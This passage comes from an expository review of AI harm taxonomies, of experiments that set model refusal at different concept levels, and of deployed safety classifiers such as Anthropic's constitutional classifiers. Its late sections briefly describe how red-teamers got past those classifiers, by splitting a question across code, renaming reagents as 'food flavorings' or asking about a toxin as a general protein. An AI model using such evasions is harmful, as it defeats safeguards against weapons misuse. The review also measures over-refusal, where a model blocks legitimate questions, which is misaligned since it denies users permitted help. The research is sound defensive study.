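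SALAD-Bench takes its broad categories from a different source. Its six domains match, almost word for word, the six harm areas in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023). Both include "human autonomy & integrity harms", a phrase two groups are unlikely to have chosen independently.

Meta also influenced MLCommons. Before Meta adopted the MLCommons list, the MLCommons group had reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies while writing v0.5 and compared its own list with 17 others, including the one from Meta's first Llama Guard.

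AILuminate, Llama Guard 3 and 4, and SalamahBench therefore count as one list rather than four in the convergence test. MLCommons set out to create a common standard, and its adoption is evidence that people wanted one, not that the categories are natural. Many countries likewise share an age of adulthood by convention.

Even when one taxonomy copies another's categories, the definitions can differ, so two developers using the same category names could block different content. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifies human trafficking as a sex crime, while AILuminate puts sex trafficking under sex-related crimes and labor trafficking under nonviolent crimes. AILuminate also allows medical or financial advice with a disclaimer, but Meta's definition rules out specialized advice altogether.

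### How people made the lists

A small group of authors wrote most of the MLCommons list over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working group and interviews with 12 experts from civil society. A category qualified if countries widely recognize the harm as illegal, or if it poses a heightened risk to society or individuals. The authors used law as a guide rather than a definition, because laws vary between countries and have gaps. Still, two committees that start from criminal law will tend to agree, and their agreement will partly reflect how legislators divided up crime.

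Most benchmark designers also choose their categories before they collect any data. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) calls the benchmarks it reviews top-down because their creators define the hazards first and then find or write prompts to match. Data collected this way is unlikely to show that the categories are wrong.

An analysis by Ghosh and colleagues provides only limited independent support for their 12 hazards. They used the k-means algorithm to group AILuminate's prompts by similarity of meaning, without giving it the categories as input. GPT-4 then named the 13 resulting clusters, using "violent crimes" and "intellectual property" twice each. But the analyst chooses the number of clusters in k-means. The suppliers had also written equal numbers of prompts for each hazard, so the clusters may largely reflect the suppliers' instructions.

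CatQA has five subcategories under each of its 11 categories, but child abuse, malware and tailored financial advice are unlikely to all divide naturally into five. SafetyFlow's agents, which didn't have to keep the numbers even, produced an uneven hierarchy with overlapping categories. For example, they put self-injury, defamation and chatbots that present themselves as human under "human rights".

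Designers learn more from the cases that don't fit their categories. The first Llama Guard had a residual category, criminal planning, for crimes that fit none of its other categories. Inan and colleagues labelled 6,769 prompts as unsafe and put 3,915 of them (58%) in that category, compared with 89 in self-harm. When Meta adopted the MLCommons list, it replaced criminal planning with more specific categories, including violent crimes, nonviolent crimes and sex crimes.

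OpenAI's list had a similar gap. The 11 categories that Inan and colleagues describe covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not crime in general. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI later announced a model that could detect additional kinds of harm, and the current list has two new categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent".

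These changes suggest that designers respond to the cases they see, as we would expect if there were a natural granularity to discover. They don't show that the new categories are the right size. AILuminate's "nonviolent crimes" category still includes arson, hacking, drug production and psychological abuse, which have little in common except that they don't fit under another heading.

### Two harms traced through the lists

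The MLCommons comparison with 17 other taxonomies is the broadest available, although it covers only the seven hazards that v0.5 tested. Its individual entries show five taxonomies with a counterpart for all seven hazards, seven with one gap, two with two gaps, and one each with three, four and five. (The accompanying summary gives four complete matches instead of five, which leaves one taxonomy out.)

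These matches are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because the standard for a counterpart was loose. A single SafetyBench category, "illegal activities", counts as covering five of the seven hazards, and "toxicity" in the Detoxify classifier counts as covering self-harm. The MLCommons paper acknowledges that some matches are imperfect and that broad categories make evaluation results hard to interpret.

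Self-harm does much better than fraud under a stricter standard. Eight of the 17 taxonomies have a category or group of terms specifically for self-harm, six cover it only through something broader, such as "general harm" or "mental health issues", and three have no counterpart. Only two name fraud or scams among their counterparts for nonviolent crime, and a third names financial crime. Newer lists show the same difference:

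| Taxonomy | Self-harm | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | One of the 12 hazards | An example of financial crime, under nonviolent crimes |
| Llama Guard 4 | One of the 14 categories | In the same place as in AILuminate |
| OpenAI moderation | A broad category and two narrower ones | No category of its own |
| CatQA | One of five subcategories of physical harm | Split between economic harm and fraud and deception |
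| HarmProfile | One of the 15 categories | One of the 15 categories, together with deception |

OpenAI's "illicit" category would cover at least some fraud, since it applies to advice on how to commit illicit acts, according to the definitions reproduced in *OpenAI Moderation API*. CatQA has two overlapping categories for fraud. "Economic harm" includes financial fraud, employment scams and investment scams, while "fraud and deception" includes phishing, identity theft and scamming, so a request for help with a fake job offer could go under either. Phishing, which looked like a good candidate for a natural kind because its parts depend on one another, is a subcategory in CatQA but isn't named in AILuminate's definitions.

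Self-harm may be easier to agree on because it clearly differs from other harms, since the person at risk is usually the user. Developers may also need a separate category for it because they want a different response. Under the first Llama Guard's policy, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, the only appropriate reply is one that links to health resources. A user who asks for help with fraud, however, can get the same refusal as one who asks for help with burglary. If the second explanation is right, designers agree because they have the same purpose, which promiscuous realism would also predict.

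The taxonomies agree on self-harm as a category but divide it differently. AILuminate divides it by behavior, into suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. OpenAI divides it by type of text, with one subcategory for people's statements that they intend to hurt themselves and another for instructions. A team of psychiatrists who worked with MLCommons proposed grading prompts by how much suicidal ideation the user shows, so that annotators can judge each response against the user's apparent risk (MLCommons, *Robust Assessment Standard*).

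None of these divisions is a finer version of another. A message about stopping eating could be classed as disordered eating in the first scheme, intent in the second and high risk in the third. A crisis line would probably want the third scheme, and a team that removes instructions from a website would want the second.

### Categories that come from company rules

Two of CatQA's 11 categories are hard to see as kinds of harm, because they mostly cover things that financial advisers and campaign staff legally do every day. "Tailored financial advice" covers retirement planning, tax planning, debt management, real estate and personal investment. "Political campaigning" includes lobbying, activism and partisan commentary as well as political misinformation.

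A company may still have good reasons to keep its chatbot away from politics and financial advice, such as fear of lawsuits over bad advice or accusations of political bias. The AI companies' acceptable use policies surveyed in the MLCommons comparison restrict both political lobbying and financial advice without human oversight. In these categories, CatQA lists things that companies don't want their products to do.

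Park and colleagues had to turn these topics into harms when they wrote pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each category. Their harmful example of financial advice is a request for a plan to put a person's whole savings into one meme stock "for a sure win", and the harmless one is a question about why diversification reduces risk. The plan is dangerous because it is reckless, and a classifier that learned to flag financial advice in general would block many ordinary requests.

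Meta's category for code interpreter abuse comes from a product feature, since it matters only if the model can run code. AILuminate explicitly ties some of its categories to the product by classing sexual content and specialized advice as contextual hazards, which a developer can leave out of testing if they aren't relevant to its product.

Taxonomies of refusal reasons mix rules and harms even more explicitly. von Recum and colleagues sorted refusals into 16 categories under two branches. One branch covers things a model should not do, such as break the law, reveal private information or disobey the developer's instructions. The other covers things it cannot do, for example because it lacks a skill or information. The 16 categories contain 992 narrower ones.

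They first tried to find categories that would not overlap and concluded that this was impossible. For example, if someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model should not produce it and also cannot, so the refusal has two reasons. For almost any set of categories, someone can write a request that fits several at once.

Categories can overlap without being arbitrary, just as one patient can have two distinct diseases. It would be more worrying if people who reviewed the same example kept disagreeing about which categories it belongs to.

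### What happens when people apply the labels

In a study by von Recum and colleagues, four annotators independently labelled the same 501 refusals. Agreement between annotators, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All four gave the same single category in 27% of cases, and in about 10% they used four or more different categories between them.

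These results probably understate agreement on ordinary refusals, because von Recum and colleagues deliberately chose unusual examples and many of the refusals in their data gave no clear reason. Some categories were also much easier to apply than others. Annotators rarely combined sexual or otherwise offensive content with another label, but they often did so with "information hazards", which is defined very broadly. They also tended to confuse reasons in the same branch, such as a fact missing from the training data and a fact too recent to be in it. The researchers suggest that some users might want to merge these.

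Labels are also hard to move from one taxonomy to another. Inan and colleagues point out that some categories have no counterpart, others have several plausible ones, and two companies can draw the line between allowed and forbidden content differently even if their categories match perfectly. They therefore avoided matching categories and tested how well a classifier built for one taxonomy worked on data labelled with another.

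Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, recall is another name for coverage, and the area summarises both across every threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of unsafe examples in the data.

Llama Guard separated safe from unsafe text in OpenAI's test data about equally well with its own categories and with OpenAI's. It scored 0.837 with its own six categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in its instructions. Adding a few examples for each OpenAI category raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier. Llama Guard's scores for individual OpenAI categories were lower, because it often correctly labelled a text unsafe but assigned it the wrong category. For example, OpenAI's list separates hate, hate that calls for violence,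 and violence, but Llama Guard's list doesn't.

OpenAI's classifier did less well in the other direction, scoring 0.764 on Llama Guard's test prompts, while Llama Guard scored 0.945. The results by category help explain why. The random scores below are estimates from the number of prompts in each category and the number of safe prompts.

| Llama Guard category | Did OpenAI's list then have a close match? | Random guessing | OpenAI's classifier |
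|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Yes | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Self-harm | Yes | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Sexual content | Yes | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Criminal planning | No | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Regulated substances | No | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | No | 0.02 | 0.04 |

OpenAI's classifier did far better than chance on self-harm but little better on drugs and weapons. At least in this case, a classifier trained on some harms didn't learn a general concept of harm that covered the others. Criminal planning is a partial exception, possibly because it includes crimes such as kidnapping that resemble the violence the classifier was trained to detect.

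Researchers who match categories usually match whole categories without checking individual prompts. *DANGERLENS* (2026) sorts prompts from several benchmarks into eight groups according to their original categories. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) pairs AILuminate's hazards with the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks clearly match indiscriminate weapons. But the paper pairs cyber offence with intellectual property and privacy violations, although AILuminate itself puts hacking under nonviolent crimes.

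### Whether agreement is stronger at the top

Agreement looks stronger for broad categories than for narrow ones. Llama Guard and OpenAI's data mostly agree on what is unsafe but agree less on the type of harm. All 17 taxonomies in the MLCommons comparison have some counterpart for violent crime and 16 have one for hate, but they divide self-harm differently.

OpenAI's classifier also scores lower on narrow categories than on the broader ones they fall under. *omni moderation information for developers* reports scores of 0.832 for harassment but 0.637 for threatening harassment, and 0.950 for sexual content but 0.872 for sexual content involving minors. The gap between the broad and narrow categories of illicit content is much smaller, at 0.747 against 0.725. These comparisons are only suggestive, because narrow categories usually have fewer examples and the score tends to fall as examples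 become rarer.

Some of the advantage of broad categories is also automatic, because merging categories can never reduce the share of cases on which two people agree. If they agree that a message is phishing, and both put phishing under fraud, they will also agree that it is fraud. With only one category, they would always agree. To show that a level is natural, researchers would need to find a point below which agreement falls much faster than the growing number of categories would explain. That would require annotators to label the same prompts at several levels of several taxonomies. The 992 narrow refusal reasons would have suited this test, but von Recum and colleagues' annotators used only the broader categories.

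The published taxonomies give little reason to expect the same natural level of detail for every harm. Designers who agree that self-harm should be its own category disagree about how to divide it, while for fraud, designers disagree about whether it should be a category at all.

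## Experiments that set refusal at different levels of a concept hierarchy

Taxonomies show where people draw boundaries, but not how a model behaves when a developer moves a boundary. Testing this requires choosing targets at several levels of one hierarchy, making a model refuse each one, and checking which other questions it stops answering. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) did this in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, using a benchmark called SELECT.

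These experiments target harmless concepts, such as rivers and novels. Most chatbots have had safety training, so if one refuses a question about explosives, the refusal could come from that training or from the technique being tested. Developers don't train models to refuse questions about rivers, so a refusal to answer one almost certainly comes from the technique.

Vasisht and colleagues took their concepts from YAGO, a public knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them). They started from five broad concepts (products, people, places, organizations and creative works) and followed "is a" links down for up to six levels. This gave them 394 single concepts, with "people" at level one and "rivers" at level four. They also built 156 composite concepts, such as "dumping plastics in rivers" and "books about people". They used GPT-4o to write questions that users might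 ask about each concept.

Suppose an operator wants a model to refuse questions about rivers. SELECT expresses generalization and specificity as percentages and adds a third measure, the abstention rate:

- Abstention rate is the share of questions about rivers that the model refuses, such as one about the most scenic rivers in Europe.
- Generalization is the share of questions about descendants, such as the Nile, that it refuses.
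- Specificity is the share of questions about siblings, such as oceans, and ancestors, such as water bodies, that it still answers.

A model might refuse 27 of 30 questions about rivers, 18 of 30 about the Nile and 6 of 30 about oceans and water bodies. It would score 90% on rivers, 60% on the Nile and 80% on oceans and water bodies, where the score is the share of questions it didn't refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100%, 100% and 0%.

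Vasisht and colleagues compared five techniques. A zero-shot prompt tells the model to refuse questions about the concept. A few-shot prompt adds six examples and asks the model to reason before it answers. Conditional activation steering changes the model's activations when a question seems to match the concept. Supervised fine-tuning is the kind of refusal training described earlier. The fifth technique follows supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies in which one is better than the other.

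The experiments included four models with public weights (Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o). The OpenAI models were tested with only the two prompts, because the other techniques need access to a model's weights.

### How far refusal spread

Most combinations of model and technique refused more than 80% of questions about the target. On descendants, the refusal rate was 19 percentage points lower on average. The best and worst results came from the same kind of prompt:

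| Model | Technique | Target refused | Descendants refused | Ancestors and siblings answered | The same, for composite targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot prompt | 97.9% | 69.2% | 95.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot prompt | 99.7% | 79.6% | 94.6% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Zero-shot prompt | 25.2% | 6.0% | 97.9% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Few-shot prompt | 99.4% | 97.6% | 23.3% | 8.2% |
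| Gemma-2 2B | Steering | 81.6% | 53.2% | 90.8% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Fine-tuning | 86.4% | 78.3% | 70.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 74.0% | 53.1% | 84.7% | 67.3% |

With the few-shot prompt, both models refused almost every question about the target concept. But GPT-4o still answered about 95% of the questions about neighbouring concepts, while Gemma-2 2B refused more than three quarters of them. Testing only the target concept would have missed this difference.

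Vasisht and colleagues tested whether the drop on descendants occurred because the models didn't know how the concepts were related, for example that the Nile is a river. They asked each model whether each narrower concept was a type or instance of the one above it. For most models and techniques, the model got the relation wrong in only about 35% of the failures. In the rest, it knew the relation and still answered the question.

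Refusal dropped 7 points on the target concept's descendants after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 21 to 26 points under prompting and steering. On Llama 3.1, refusal under prompting and steering fell a further 20% to 60% from one step below the target concept to five steps below, while refusal after fine-tuning held steady or rose. So a developer who uses a prompt to block a broad concept may fail to block its most specific cases.

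Part of the advantage of fine-tuning probably comes from the examples. Half of the questions that taught the fine-tuned models to refuse were about descendants, compared with a quarter for steering and none for the zero-shot prompt. (Two of the three refusals in the few-shot prompt were about descendants, but three examples don't teach much.)

Vasisht and colleagues also judge that fine-tuning offers the best balance, because its generalization and specificity differ by only about 10 points on average. A small gap is a questionable standard, since a model that scored 50% on both would have no gap. Across the four open models, fine-tuning averages 79% generalization and 69% specificity, while steering averages 61% and 86%. The two scores add up to nearly the same total for each technique, so the better technique depends on whether a missed case or a wrong refusal is worse.

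### What changed with the level

On Llama 3.1, refusal was easier to enforce for narrower concepts. The abstention rate rose by about 7% between level one and level five, and generalization rose too, but specificity fell. Most of the other models showed similar trends, some of them weaker. Vasisht and colleagues conclude that refusing narrower concepts leads to over-refusal. If they are right, a developer can't assume that a narrower target will interfere less with related topics.

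SELECT provides a small test of whether some concepts are natural targets, since those concepts should be easy to refuse whichever technique is used. The easy concepts mostly differed between techniques. For most pairs of techniques, the rank correlation between results on individual concepts was below 0.5, although it was 0.67 between the two prompts and 0.61 between the two kinds of fine-tuning. Results were much more strongly correlated between models that used the same technique. With few-shot prompting, for example, the correlation between Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2 9B was 0.81. A concept's frequency in a large sample of training text predicted little about the results. How easy a concept is to refuse therefore seems to depend more on the technique than on the concept itself.

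Composite targets lowered specificity by a further 5 to 29 points, depending on the model and technique, although the models refused the targets almost as often as before. Fine-tuned models answered only 48% of questions about neighbouring composites. Harmful requests are often composites too, more like "dumping plastics in rivers" than "rivers". Making a virus more transmissible, for example, combines an act with a subject that is legitimate on its own. A model that learns to react to one half of such a combination will refuse harmless questions that share that half.

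### Level or distance

The fall in specificity doesn't show that narrowness itself causes over-refusal, because narrow concepts also tend to have siblings that are closer in meaning. For example, "rivers" and "oceans" are more alike than "people" and "places", which are at the top of the hierarchy. A model could confuse rivers with oceans because they are similar, not because of their level.

Specificity also doesn't measure quite the same thing at each level, because a concept at level five has four ancestors and a concept at level one has none. A question about an ancestor can be about the target too. Someone who asks about Europe's water bodies may well want to hear about rivers, but SELECT would count refusing that question as a mistake.

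In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) isolated distance by keeping the target fixed and changing only the questions. They started with harmful training requests and had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each one and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of it legally. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless version in three steps, each further from the original.

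They took a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. The model then refused 71.4% of the closest harmless versions, and 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% of the successive rewordings. Before the fine-tuning, it refused fewer than 4% of each set. The target stayed the same, so its level can't explain the decline, though the most distant rewordings are also vaguer, which may account for some of it. When another model refused a harmless question, its internal activations were closer to those for the stripped training requests than when it answered one.

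If distance is the main cause, developers can address it without changing the target. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples of ordinary answers with 248 answers to the stripped requests. Refusals on Koala, a set of harmless user questions, fell from 57.2% to 21.1%, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Similarly, in the Challenger experiment on unlearning, examples close to the boundary protected neighbouring knowledge much better than general ones.

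### Why lower specificity need not mean more over-blocking

Narrow targets may block fewer legitimate requests overall, even if they do lower specificity. In SELECT, an operator who targets rivers wants the model to refuse every question about rivers, so none of those refusals counts as a mistake. But most questions about dangerous pathogens are legitimate, so the main harm of a broad safety target is that the model refuses legitimate questions about the target itself. SELECT's specificity measure doesn't count those refusals.

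In the invented biology example from earlier, the broad target blocked 1,500 legitimate requests and the narrow one blocked 50. If the narrow measure also wrongly blocked 30% of the other 1,450 legitimate questions about pathogens, it would block 485 in total, about a third as many as the broad target. With specificity as poor as that of Gemma-2 2B under the few-shot prompt, the total would be about 1,160. The narrow target would lose its advantage only if it also blocked many legitimate requests unrelated to pathogens, or if the broad target blocked none of those.

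### How to recognize a refusal

SELECT identifies refusals mainly by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". A second rule catches replies that begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. On 934 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, this method was right 93.8% of the time, but it mistook 8.8% of answers for refusals. Errors at that rate could shift a specificity score by several points, but they would create a false trend across levels only if the error rate differed between levels.

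Such errors may be more common for composite concepts. The list of phrases includes "illegal", and one of the composites is drinking alcohol in parks. A helpful answer warning that drinking is illegal in some parks could count as a refusal, which would make specificity look worse than it was.

Phrase matching also makes the opposite mistake. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares it with the Llama Guard classifier on 91,090 replies to harmful prompts and reports that the two disagreed on 9,653. In 8,917 of these cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Some of those replies advised the user to be kind to people online. In an experiment on Gemma-2 9B, Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found that a phrase-based classifier counted every reply to questions about the model's own instructions as a refusal.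 A language model judge called 65% of those replies refusals and 35% deflections.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) argues that phrase matching no longer works for detecting refusals in leading models, which can avoid a question by changing the subject or arguing for another view. Researchers still use it. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, for example, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten fixed phrases.

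### Methods that let an operator choose the level

The steering technique in SELECT is similar to one by Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Ordinary steering towards refusal makes a model refuse everything. Lee and colleagues add a condition, so that the model changes course only when a prompt matches the target. The method uses two vectors, a condition vector $c$ that detects the topic and a behavior vector $v$ that pushes towards refusal:

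$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h, \operatorname{proj}_c h) > \theta\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation and $\operatorname{proj}_c h$ is the part of it that lies along the condition vector. The function $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how closely the two point the same way, $\theta$ is the threshold for a match, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. (At some layers, the comparison runs the other way.)

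The operator sets the level by choosing the prompts that define $c$. Lee and colleagues made one broad vector for "harmful" from 4,050 prompts across the 45 SORRY-Bench categories. With this vector, Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful test prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Qwen 1.5's rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones.

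Those harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so they are a weak test of hard negatives. In SELECT, the test questions came from neighbouring concepts, and steering wrongly caused refusals on about 14% of them. The models and targets differ, but the comparison suggests that the measured rate of over-blocking depends strongly on which harmless examples are used.

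An operator can also join narrower vectors with rules, such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a category, which could suit a chatbot that should only discuss health. Lee and colleagues found that this restriction worked better for categories further in meaning from the others. For example, a model restricted to hate speech rejected other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. Both categories came from the same list, so this is further evidence that distance in meaning matters when the level stays roughly the same.

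A developer can train a model to begin each refusal with a category refusal token, a special marker for the type of refusal, such as violence or self-harm. A language model assigns a probability to everything it might write next, so an operator can make one type of refusal more or less likely by adjusting the probability of its marker. The developer must choose the types before training, because the operator can separately control only categories that someone has labelled.

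Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, studied a version of Llama 3 8B trained in this way. They found that the training gave the categories separable directions inside the model, and they used those directions to steer it. A small probe determines whether the steering pushes the model towards refusal or away from it. Across several benchmarks, the steered model refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones.

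The categories may be separable because the developer trained the model to separate them. If so, refusal tokens create useful controls at a level the developer picked, rather than reveal a level that was already there. In models without such training, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for 11 types of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

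### Newer models and harmful targets

Apparently nobody has repeated the SELECT comparison on harmful concepts or on models newer than those of 2024. *RefusalBench* (2025) covers somewhat newer models, but it tests whether they refuse when the documents supplied with a question are too flawed to support an answer. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on one of the benchmark's two tests, at 73.0%, but it scored only 36.1% on the other, which used several documents per question. Selective refusal was evidently still hard for that generation of models, but these results don't show whether concept level affects it.

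The closest study of levels is *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents the SteerEval benchmark. SteerEval tests whether prompts and steering can make a model express a personality trait, sentiment or language style at three levels of detail. For personality, the target might be autonomy in general at the broadest level, an emphasis on making one's own choices at the next, and the word "self-authored" at the finest.

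On Gemma-2 9B, steering with a difference of averages scored 3.10 out of 4 at each of the first two levels for personality and 0.05 at the third. A simple prompt scored 2.99, 3.21 and 3.17 at the three levels. The drop in the steering score may not contradict SELECT, where narrower targets were easier to enforce, because the two benchmarks define levels differently. SELECT's finer levels are narrower topics, while SteerEval's finest level requires particular words. SteerEval also doesn't test neighbouring concepts, so it doesn't show whether the more detailed targets caused spillover.

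## Harm classifiers and deployed safeguards with broad and narrow policies

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and add a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that scores requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. To change which harms it targets, the developer rewrites a policy and retrains the classifier. Companies can run these classifiers on real traffic to measure how often ordinary users are blocked, which an experiment like SELECT can't show.

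### How a written policy becomes a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of content to block and content to allow. The paper's example for chemical weapons blocks conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and about ways around export controls and supplier checks.

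The list of allowed content is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and school laboratory work, and harmless requests that share words with the blocked ones, such as scaling up agricultural production or purifying natural gas. Some entries are harmful but have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing scams and counterfeit money. This classifier should let them through because it covers only chemical weapons. The allowed list therefore narrows the target much as a retain set does in unlearning.

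A language model without safety training then writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues translate and paraphrase these examples or disguise them with known jailbreaks, and they use another model to generate new attacks. They train two classifiers on the results and a large pool of ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through.

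Each classifier produces a score, so the developer must also choose a threshold above which it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on over-blocking. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations, and the refusal rate for single requests could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

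With these limits in place, a better policy may increase coverage rather than reduce over-blocking, because a classifier that separates harmful from harmless text more cleanly can catch more attacks before it reaches the limit. This probably explains why Sharma and colleagues found that robustness dropped when they left out the list of allowed content.

### Before and after Anthropic refined its policy

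The first version of Anthropic's classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the harmful questions in a domain. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody submitted a strategy that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so they were impractical to deploy.

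Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds, made the training examples more varied and switched to a smaller classifier. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested further designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| System | Weapons covered | Traffic refused | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four types | About 44% | No universal jailbreak found |
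| 2025 improved method | All four types | About 1.74% | Fewer successful attacks than the prototype |
| 2025 improved method | Chemical only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Over 95% of test jailbreaks blocked, against 14% without classifiers |
| 2026 test of the earlier design | All four types | 0.073% | 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts |
| 2026 production design | All four types | 0.050% | 1 serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

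The drop from 44% to 1.74% came without a change in the policy's subject matter, so a developer can evidently remove most over-blocking while still covering a whole class of weapons. But Sharma and colleagues changed the allowed list, the thresholds, the data and the classifier together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from refining the policy. They report that refining the allowed list reduces false positives, but add that they haven't tested all their practical advice in controlled experiments.

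The improved method refused less traffic with the chemical policy than with the policy for all four types of weapon, as we would expect from a narrower target. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the one for the chemical policy is an increase over an unprotected model and the other is a false positive rate.

Both figures are also averages over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Sharma and colleagues note that false positives increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. Suppose chemistry made up 2% of traffic and all the extra refusals fell there. An overall increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean refusing an additional 19% of chemistry questions, which a chemist would consider a serious fault.

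The 2026 results come from changes in design rather than policy. The earlier design checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could split a harmful question across a computer program or have the model call reagents "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that judges the answer together with the request. In the final version, a linear probe on the model's activations checks every exchange first and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

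Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a drop of about seven-eighths. In their own tests, the earlier design refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The robustness figures are also uncertain because the counts are so small. The best design had one vulnerability, and an intermediate design without the separate probe had two in 226,000 attempts. Still, over-blocking and successful attacks both fell relative to the earlier design, although the target was no narrower. Lower over-blocking in a new product is therefore weak evidence that its developer has found a better level of detail for defining harm.

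The 2025 attacks reveal one weakness of a narrow target. Many of the most successful attackers rewrote a dangerous question as a more general, harmless-looking one, for example by asking about a protein instead of naming the toxin. They moved up the concept hierarchy to a parent concept, where most questions are legitimate. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the resulting answers were often less useful than their scores indicated. An answer about proteins in general may well omit what matters about the toxin.

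### A policy with 2,940 subcategories

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, applies the idea of a written constitution in much more detail. Its classifiers, which anyone can download, screen requests for many kinds of harm. The constitution has 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The classifiers use 75 labels, each of which combines a verdict with a category, and an application can reduce these to "safe" or "unsafe". The constitution's fine divisions mainly organize the training data.

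Many of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories describe harmless content. Seventeen of its policies, with 524 subcategories, cover ordinary harmless subjects such as education and programming. The other 29 policies mix harmful subcategories with harmless ones close to the boundary. The report describes only one policy in full, the one on violence, which has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones. If that ratio held for all 29 policies, about 1,300 subcategories would describe harm, which is still far more than the dozen or so in most public taxonomies.

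One of HaloGuard's two main reasons for dividing harm so finely is coverage. A language model given a broad instruction, such as "write requests about violence", tends to produce a few obvious kinds of request. Thousands of narrower instructions make it produce unusual kinds too.

The other reason is that HaloGuard pairs each harmful subcategory with a hard negative, a harmless counterpart that has the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. For the use of accelerants in arson, the counterpart might be a question about how investigators detect accelerants after a fire. A classifier can't separate the two by reacting to the word "accelerant", so it has to learn something closer to intent. According to the report, a counterpart can exist only if the harm is narrow enough. A category as broad as "violence", for example, has no obvious harmless counterpart.

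But a developer doesn't need a fine taxonomy to get narrow examples of harm, because individual requests are already narrow. In the experiment on distance described earlier, Xue and colleagues made their harmless counterparts directly from single requests, without a subcategory for each. A fine taxonomy may still help a developer organize the work and check that no important kind of request is missing, but that is a weaker claim than HaloGuard's.

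The report also admits three risks of fine taxonomies:

- Some subcategories may have too few examples. HaloGuard sets a target number for each and repeats examples from those that fall short.
- Similar subcategories may put the boundary between safe and unsafe in different places. HaloGuard lists the legitimate uses that people could most easily confuse with each harm, and assigns each policy a level of risk that determines how much to allow.
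- Labels may be wrong more often. HaloGuard limits the damage by using only two verdicts and having another model check the examples.

Because the verdict is only safe or unsafe, many mistakes about the type of harm have little effect. A classifier that mistakes a request for arson advice for one about explosives still blocks the request. An error matters only if it changes the verdict or if the application handles the two harms differently.

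### What HaloGuard's results leave open

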